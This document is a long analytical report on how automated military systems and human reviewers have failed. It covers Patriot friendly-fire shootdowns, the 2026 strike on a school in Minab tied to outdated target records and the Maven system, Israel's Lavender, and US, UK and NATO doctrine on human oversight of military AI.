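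The Tornado's transponder should have prevented the mistake, but it had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery could not check Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The British Board of Inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

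The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but that may include the time before they began to consider firing and the flight of their own missile. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a real anti-radiation missile. They also couldn't easily get a second opinion, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and had no wide picture of the aircraft around them.

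*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises the US investigation, which emphasised the failed transponder. The British Board treated that as one of eight contributory factors, alongside the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training and the routes that aircraft had to fly. The British account is more convincing because some transponders are bound to fail in a large air campaign, and a safe system has to allow for that. Neither account lists fatigue as a cause. The crew fired at nearly three in the morning, when the body clock is close to its low point, but the Board's summary does not include how long they had been awake.

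On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* called it the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre "had to quickly launch" a missile in response and ordered the threatened battery to launch status. The investigators found that the launch violated procedures.

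That summary does not explain the false track. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, attributes it to interference between Patriot radars placed too close together. By his account, the centre ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order anyone to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the system fired by itself once the launchers were ready. If he is right, the people in the centre misjudged both what was in the sky and how the system would respond to their order. They may also have taken two batteries' reports as confirming each other, although two radars of the same type can suffer from the same interference.

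No public source gives the crew's decision time in minutes. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

According to a leaked US Army briefing reported by CBS-11, a Texas television station, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. This warning was not passed on to other Patriot units. Iraqi aircraft hardly flew during the war, but in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units. If each unit could have observed each flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false classifications.

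### Training crews to trust the system

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The Tornado's destruction was therefore due less to a lapse by one crew than to training that made such an error likely when the software was wrong.

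John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of these systems, led the Army's internal work on the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he argues that crews had come to trust the automation without question and had in practice handed control to it. Army training relied on drills, which teach people to carry out a known sequence quickly. But supervising Patriot meant recognising the unusual case in which the sequence was wrong, and this takes more expertise than operating the equipment by hand. Automating a job like this is therefore not a reason to staff it with less experienced people.

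Hawley's account is an expert's interpretation, not an experiment, but it fits the laboratory finding that people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Exercises could include friendly aircraft with dead transponders. In 1988, Fogarty similarly suggested that some drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes.

Better equipment has not ended these mistakes. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The strike group had spent several hours fighting off drones and missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly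 markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile. As with the Sides in 1988, someone outside the firing ship judged the contact more accurately. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement issued within hours, gave no cause.

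### Why "unknown" is misread

Soldiers on the ground can carry a smaller version of IFF. They point it at a person or vehicle, and it reports a friend if the target has a working transponder with the right code. Otherwise it reports "unknown", because it cannot detect an enemy.

The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on the mix of targets, even when the device works equally well. Suppose a soldier checks 80 friends, 15 civilians and 5 enemies, and 5 percent of friends' transponders fail. The device will report 24 unknowns (4 friends, 15 civilians and 5 enemies), and only about one in five will be an enemy. With 40 friends, 10 civilians and 50 enemies, the same device would report 62 unknowns, and about four in five would be enemies.

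People tend to treat a reply of "unknown" as though it meant "enemy", partly because they expect a device made to distinguish friends from enemies to give one answer or the other. Official labels can encourage this. On the Vincennes, an operator had marked the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way if that label had stayed.

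*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested whether telling people how reliable an identification aid is helps them use it. In a simulated combat task, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at targets, with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told only half of the participants what it was. They measured how much the aid changed each participant's response criterion, the signal detection theory term for readiness to call a target hostile. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

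A reliability figure given in a briefing is easy to forget in a fight, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, showed the aid's reliability on the display. People relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was part of the identification symbol than when it appeared separately. This makes sense because an overloaded soldier would otherwise have to look in two places and combine the information.

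Both experiments support telling users how reliable an aid is, but that reliability has to be known first. In the worked example, "unknown" indicates an enemy 21 percent of the time in one place and 81 percent in the other, and the device cannot detect which place it is in. If civilians have returned to a town, a figure from last month's fighting could make a soldier wrongly confident that an "unknown" target is an enemy. A plain statement that the target has not replied is more dependable. Neither experiment tested people who were short of sleep.

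### Sorting without sleep

The West Point experiment mentioned earlier comes closest to testing how lost sleep affects this kind of judgement. Todd Maddox and David Schnyer, psychologists at the University of Texas at Austin, studied information integration, in which a person combines several features at a glance without being able to explain the rule. Maddox compared this to a soldier's split-second decision about whether someone is an enemy, a civilian or a comrade.

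The 49 cadets did a categorisation task twice, 24 hours apart. Between the sessions, 28 slept and 21 stayed awake. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* gives their accuracy:

| | End of day one | Start of day two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slept (28 cadets) | 74.0% | 78.3% | +4.3 points |
| Stayed awake (21 cadets) | 73.1% | 70.7% | −2.4 points |

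The two changes differ by 6.7 points, mostly because the rested cadets improved. They were still learning the task, and sleep may have helped. An experienced operator with little left to learn might lose only about 2.4 points. The effect also varied between people. Accuracy fell much more among cadets who switched from quick overall judgement to deliberate rules, and *Partial sleep in the context of augmentation of brain function*, a review, notes that only some of the sleep-deprived participants showed a deficit.

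Psychologists design information-integration categories so that no simple rule sorts them correctly, and anyone who relies on one will make mistakes. A known procedure like the one that helped the tired students in Berlin would therefore not have helped the cadets. Such a procedure could help a tired air-defence crew check height and transponder codes, but would be less useful for a track with conflicting clues. The cadets sorted items after one night awake, with no weapon, team or machine advice, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often a tired crew would misidentify an aircraft.

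Smith and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller experiment with a more realistic task, summarised in *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*. They gave 15 active-duty soldiers two hours in bed a night and tested them on a demanding shooting task with friendly and enemy targets. The soldiers made more errors after one such night, and after two they also detected fewer high-value targets, but their accuracy in hitting enemies did not change significantly. A commander who tested tired soldiers only on marksmanship could therefore conclude they were fit to fight.

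*Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Fatigue Effects on Aviation Related Tasks* (Wilson, Russell and Caldwell, 2006) describes an experiment run for the US Air Force in which nine people stayed awake for a night and supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves. They searched radar images for targets, marked six in each before a deadline, and dealt with faults on the aircraft. Performance on the study's tasks declined in the last one or two of the five sessions, though the size of the decline varied by task and measure. All nine used the same automation throughout, so the experiment could not show whether it protected them from the effects of fatigue. Nobody appears to have tested a combat identification aid on people who had gone without sleep.

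## Building and checking lists of ground targets

Staff can study a building for months before anyone fires at it, which gives them time for checks that an air-defence crew cannot make. They also depend more on old records, because many fixed targets entered a database years before anyone planned to strike them. On 28 February 2026, US missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US military database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

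### From a database record to a strike

The US military calls the path from a possible target to an attack the kill chain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, it has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to the commander's aims), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. For a planned strike on a fixed site, the steps in US doctrine are roughly these:

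| Step | What staff do | Check for civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Describe the site's position and function in a database | Compare the entry with recent pictures and other sources |
| Nomination | Propose the site because striking it would serve the commander's aim | Look for it on the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places |
| Vetting | Judge whether the intelligence supports the description | Ask whether the site still has the function in the record |
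| Validation and legal review | Judge whether the strike would serve the aim and be lawful | Ask whether the site is a military target and whether civilian harm would be excessive |
| Choice of weapon | Pick the weapon, aim point and time | Estimate the harm nearby and change the weapon, angle or hour to reduce it |
| Approval | The commander accepts, rejects or postpones the strike | Weigh the remaining doubts and the expected harm |
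| Strike | A crew fires | Stop if civilians come into view |

Vetting checks whether the description of a site is true, while validation checks whether striking a site of that description would be useful and lawful. If vetting fails, a lawyer's opinion may be correct for the site as described but not for the actual site, for example because a listed barracks no longer exists.

The estimate of harm has the same weakness. It mainly covers people and buildings around a target whose identity the staff have already accepted, so if a school were listed as a barracks, the estimate would include people nearby but not the pupils. The no-strike list protects a school only if someone has recorded the building as a school. If the strike uses a cruise missile, which flies to coordinates, no pilot looks at the building first as a last check.

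Staff now use the Maven Smart System after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. In past conflicts, they needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of Minab told reporters that, before the attack on Iran, Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. Staff can therefore judge more quickly whether a target is useful, but the time saved does not make the target's description more accurate.

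### Why a correct algorithm fails on an old record

Software whose only rule is to nominate every IRGC naval site on the coast would nominate a school if its database listed the school as such a site. It would have applied its rule correctly, and a test that compared its nominations with the database would find no error.

Records go wrong because places change. If 0.2 percent of the military sites in a database pass to civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries, then after seven years the share of wrong entries is

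1 − 0.998⁷ = 1.4 percent

or about 14 in every 1,000. A better ranking method cannot find those 14, because nothing in the entries distinguishes them from the other 986. Faster software only reaches them sooner.

Adding reviewers may not help either if they all rely on the same source. If four people each have a 70 percent chance of noticing a wrong entry, and each looks at separate evidence, all four will miss it less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.008). But if all four read the same database entry, none of them can see that it is wrong, and the error passes every time with four approvals on file.

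New evidence has to reach a target's entry on the list or the people reading it. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, but they protect against an outdated record only if one of them contains the change and something compares it with the record.

### The strike on the school

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first morning of the US and Israeli war with Iran. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a provincial governor, puts the strike at about 10:45, around an hour after the bombing began.

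The Los Angeles Times account reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, while Iranian state media claimed that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. The totals are uncertain, but in every count most of the dead are children.

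The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Straight Arrow News describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Outsiders can check these details by examining the images. Reuters, quoted on doc.surf, found that the school had a "vivid website and yearslong online presence".

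The explanation of how the school stayed on the list is less well supported. Most of it comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg News. Several outlets have republished or retold Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement adds little to its credibility.

According to these officials, one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the primary intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database kept the old classification, so anyone who opened the entry in 2026 would have seen no sign that a colleague had questioned it.

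The Free Press Journal, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials also used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery from early 2019 should have shown the changes visible in the commercial image from 2018. The planners' imagery may have been older than reported or less detailed than the commercial image, or nobody may have recognised the changes it showed. New imagery would solve the first two problems, but the third requires an analyst with the time and training to examine the imagery.

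In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes on some Iranian targets even though the targeting systems carried warnings that the records for those targets were outdated and needed review. CNN cited three people familiar with the decisions, two of whom said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Straight Arrow News, which summarises the report, names the sources of the old intelligence as the Modernized Integrated Database and the newer system due to replace it. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the story.

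Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. The officials did not know why staff expected this. According to the Free Press Journal, investigators found that those involved were highly confident the site was an IRGC facility.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the systems had already marked the school's record as outdated, someone had a reason to doubt it without Maven. The warning may have appeared in the source databases but not in Maven, or commanders may have seen it while their staff did not. There may also have been so many warnings that people stopped paying attention, as happens with other alarms, but no public account includes the number of records that carried one. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Better software can supply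 a missing warning, but a commander can overrule a better warning as easily as a poor one.

### The missing reviewers

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Their work included mapping where civilians lived, assessing who was likely to be present and developing less dangerous ways to strike. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on this mission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department eliminated around 90 percent of the mission and cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. It later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

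None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike, the officials told Bloomberg. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so even a team of ten might not have seen the file. They were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site. But a review would at least have made someone responsible for asking who was inside, a job that perhaps none of the other reviewers saw as theirs.

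The Pentagon has not publicly answered these questions. It opened its investigation in March, and the officials said it had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), published on 22 November by the Russian site 72news.ru and relaying an article in The Atlantic, noted that nobody had yet given the causes of the strike. The report does not seem to have been published by late November. The most that US officials have said on the record is that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an IRGC base.

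### People, software and haste

Early accounts of the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected a common wartime error. A week later, the unnamed sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, agreed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

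An outdated record can cause a disaster without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the site as a target after misidentifying it as a military supply office. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such errors lacked the embassy's current address, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The case closely resembles Minab, where a doubt also failed to reach the right people.

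Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often have expectations that differ from the contract. If so, Central Command's staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software did it, even if Palantir is right about its obligations. Showing the date of the last human review beside each target might have prevented such a misunderstanding. Public accounts don't describe what Maven's screen showed.

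Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school for a military site is too narrow, because software can amplify failures it did not create. This fits the public evidence better than blaming either people or AI alone. The error was in the record, and Maven may have made it more dangerous by speeding up work on the target list and giving staff a false sense that the list had been checked.

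It is unknown whether a slower process would have saved the school. Staff working by hand would have started from the same entry. But they would probably have finalised fewer targets before the first day, so they would have had more time to check each one and might have looked at a recent picture.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising the list. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from haste in an emergency, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. A fixed compound would still have been there a week later, but defenders of speed can argue for hurrying to hit launchers because a slower opening would have given Iran time to move them and hit back.

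### How long a proper check would take

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, enough to open a recent picture, compare it with an older one, look the place up on a public map and search other systems for notes. Reviewing 1,000 targets would then take 500 person-hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. The table compares this with faster rates. The second and third rows use the 18th Airborne Corps officer's estimates of his own pace without and with Maven.

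| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed for one 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 3 |
| 45 seconds | 12.5 | About 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1, for less than half the shift |

Staff can check fixed targets before a war starts, so they could have completed the 500 hours of review if someone had decided on it early enough. Working 12-hour shifts, three people could have finished in two weeks, whereas finishing in one day would have required 42 reviewers, a large team to find. Central Command's former team of ten could have done the work in just over four days, but its single remaining civilian-harm specialist would have needed nearly 42.

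Checking targets gets harder once the war is under way. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month. Checking each one for half an hour would take 6,500 person-hours, or 18 people working 12-hour shifts every day for 30 days. Many of those targets would also have been new, so no one could have checked them in advance. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who said armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

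The calculation also assumes that a reviewer works as well in the twelfth hour as in the first. Tired people can check carefully, but the students in the Berlin experiment took 16 percent longer over each fault at night. At that pace, the review would take about 580 hours instead of 500. Wrong entries are also rare, which makes them easy to miss. If reviewers missed 30 percent of them, as people did in the laboratory searches for rare items, about 4 of the 14 wrong entries in the earlier example would get through, even if the reviewers had a recent picture of every site.

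No public account of Minab gives how long the planners and reviewers had been working or how much they had slept. The missiles struck when it was about 02:15 in Tampa, where Central Command has its headquarters, but the hour is little evidence of fatigue because staff had put the school on the list earlier. No one seems to have published a test of Maven with tired targeting staff.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system illustrates the limits of a 20-second target review. *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people, whose homes became possible targets.

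The officers said that a manual check of several hundred of these people found the software was right about 90 percent of the time, and that the army then allowed its wide use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 would have had only a loose link to an armed group or none. This estimate counts everyone wrongly marked, whether or not they were killed.

Abraham reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so this check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake. It could not catch a man marked because he shared a militant's name or now had a militant's old phone. The phone is another case of a stale record, since the link between the number and the militant was once correct. Keating repeats the article's description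 of the officers as a "rubber stamp", which seems fair if the check was as Abraham describes, because it could not detect most of the likely errors.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and the army's own orders.

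The two accounts of the review could both be true, because the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. Six officers said it gave people scores, while the military said it only brought together what analysts already knew. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has a clear interest in denying their account. Without the system's records or an outside audit, the figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent remain serious allegations from people in a position to know.

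Lavender and the process at Minab handled different kinds of target. The officers in Israel had an estimate of how often Lavender was wrong, but Central Command has not published an estimate of how many of its records were out of date. An army that doesn't know its error rate may assume that the rate is close to zero. If it knows the rate, it can decide whether the rate is acceptable, and others can hold it to that decision.

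### Using software to protect civilians

Software could help protect civilians by doing the checks that people failed to do at Minab. A program can compare every site on a list with last week's imagery, without the lapses in attention that people have when they check hundreds of sites. It can also search public maps for schools and hospitals, find notes in other systems and hold back any target whose record is past its review date. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automated checks against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing whatever they flag. The Minab school should have been easy to identify, since it had a website and its playground was visible from space.

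Such a check could also reduce the review work. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 that are now civilian, and the software flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. People would then have 107 targets to examine, which at half an hour each takes about 54 person-hours instead of 500. The two civilian sites that the software missed would stay on the list. An overloaded staff benefits most from this, provided commanders don't use the time saved to add more targets.

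Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report of September 2026. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. Officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets itself.

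Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. Someone has to make sure each correction reaches the source database, or the same wrong entry may appear on another target list. This was the original problem at Minab, where an analyst had the right information but it was not in the database.

There is little evidence so far that these changes save lives. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the new checks had caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many. Nobody has said how many of the flags were false or how many civilian sites the software missed. The military could test the new version by running it on old target lists that include known mistakes, using only the information available before each strike. It could then give the flags to rested and tired reviewers and compare how often each group acted on them.

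Confidence scores can't replace such a test. Military Times, citing Major General Daniel Simpson, reported that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90 percent.

The longest record of strikes with an early version of Maven is not encouraging. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the periods before and after the software's object detection arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version published by The Intercept:

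| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The software may not have caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The comparison therefore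 can't show that the software made things worse, but it also doesn't support the claim that the software made strikes safer.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 case in which Maven worked as its designers intended. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men in the vehicle died and the survivor lost an arm. He says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. If he is right, the software found the vehicle without helping the commander identify who was in it.

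Software that looks for signs of civilians would address that gap more directly, but even accurate warnings are not enough if commanders can ignore them. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already been warned about old records and went ahead. A stricter rule would automatically remove any target with an overdue review from the list, and a named officer would have to examine new evidence before restoring it. Whoever wanted to strike the site would then be responsible for the half-hour check, and a staff that ran out of time would strike fewer targets.

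## Doctrine on human-machine teaming

An armed force that wants to drop every target whose review is overdue has to put that rule in writing. It could do so in doctrine, which describes how forces should fight; in a directive, which sets out what officials must do; or in a strategy, which sets priorities and deadlines. Many such documents now call for human-machine teaming, which means dividing work between people and software so that each covers the other's weaknesses.

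### Who should do what

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), describes teams in which machines process large amounts of data quickly and people supply context, purpose and judgement. The ministry expected the advantage to go to whoever combined the two best. A concept note guides thinking and spending but is not binding. US Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is also closer to advice than to an order. It presents AI as support for airmen's decisions and says they should learn its limits.

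This division of work only works if people are fit to do their share. Under the doctrine, people must notice when a situation no longer fits the machine's assumptions, which is close to what the sleep-deprived volunteers in *Feedback Blunting* could not do. Neither note divides the work differently for rested and tired crews.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They kept these principles when they revised their strategy in 2024. Governability, which matters most for a watch, calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The off switch is useful only if the person on watch notices that something is wrong. Each country has to turn the principle into rules for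 its own crews.

US targeting doctrine has begun to describe a smaller role for humans. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revised text contrasts today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

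A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future, so this doesn't contradict the doctrine. But moving from initiating to monitoring would expose officers to the vigilance decrement, especially if the system rarely made errors for them to catch.

China is harder to assess because its armed forces do not publish their current operating rules. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that many Chinese defence experts doubted whether military AI was trustworthy enough. Because these articles record debate among specialists rather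 than rules for watch officers, they are not firm evidence that China will accept less human review than the United States.

### The US rule for autonomous weapons

The most detailed US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and their controls must be understandable to trained operators, clearly show the system's status and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

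Breaking Defense reported that the directive's 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limit on developing autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, before development and again before use. Human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review. The exemption fits weapons such as Patriot and Phalanx, whose crews have the least time to think. These systems must still meet the directive's standards for testing and training.

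Critics object most to the word "appropriate". In a June 2026 letter to the armed services committees, the campaign group ARI (2026) complained that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. US diplomats have defended the flexibility since at least 2018, arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. It is reasonable to expect different levels for a missile interceptor and a planned air strike, but an inspector can't test whether a crew has met the standard unless it includes a measure, such as a minimum time or a list of things the operator must have seen.

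A new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may be close. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its terms, and no revised text seems to have become public by early November. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

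### Why decision aids escape the directive

The directive applies only to weapons. The software that classified the Tornado as a missile was part of Patriot, so the directive covers a system like it. Maven proposes targets but doesn't fire at them, so on an ordinary reading the directive doesn't cover it. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer chose doesn't select its own target. An officer could therefore take a wrong target from Maven and send a missile to it without using anything the directive treats as an autonomous weapon.

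Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports for CNN that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the kill chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Even if he is right, his statement does not establish how much the software influences those decisions.

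The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill lists planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas the reasoning inside an AI system is almost impossible to follow.

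CSIS would go further and treat the kill chain, including its software, as a weapon system. This would reflect how strikes now happen, but it could bring much ordinary software under weapons rules. A weather display influences the choice of weapon, as it did with the infrared-guided missile in DASH, and few people would want senior officials to approve each new one. The House wording is better targeted, though someone would still have to define "materially". Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. Senators have proposed their own limits, and Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that important gaps in protecting civilians remain.

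The gap is smaller in Britain because its main policy covers AI throughout defence, including AI that is not part of a weapon. Part 1 of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires teams to assess ethical risks and seek higher-level approval as those risks rise. It also makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their parts of the ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report from those officers. A British planning aid therefore has an official responsible for it from the start, although that does not guarantee that anyone tests it with tired users.

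### Training, testing, time and rest

The table compares the texts that set requirements or principles. It includes the six tenets of responsible AI that the Pentagon issued in a 2021 memo.

| Text | Training | Testing with real users | Time to review | Crew rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023), weapons only | Operators and commanders must understand the system's limits | Realistic operational tests | No minimum | Not mentioned |
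| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets (2021) | Education and training for users | Testing, user feedback and monitoring in use | No minimum | Not mentioned |
| Pentagon's AI strategy (January 2026) | No standard for users of decision aids | Priority on fast fielding | No minimum | Not mentioned |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Required for people who work with AI | Testing throughout the system's life | No minimum | No limit on hours awake |
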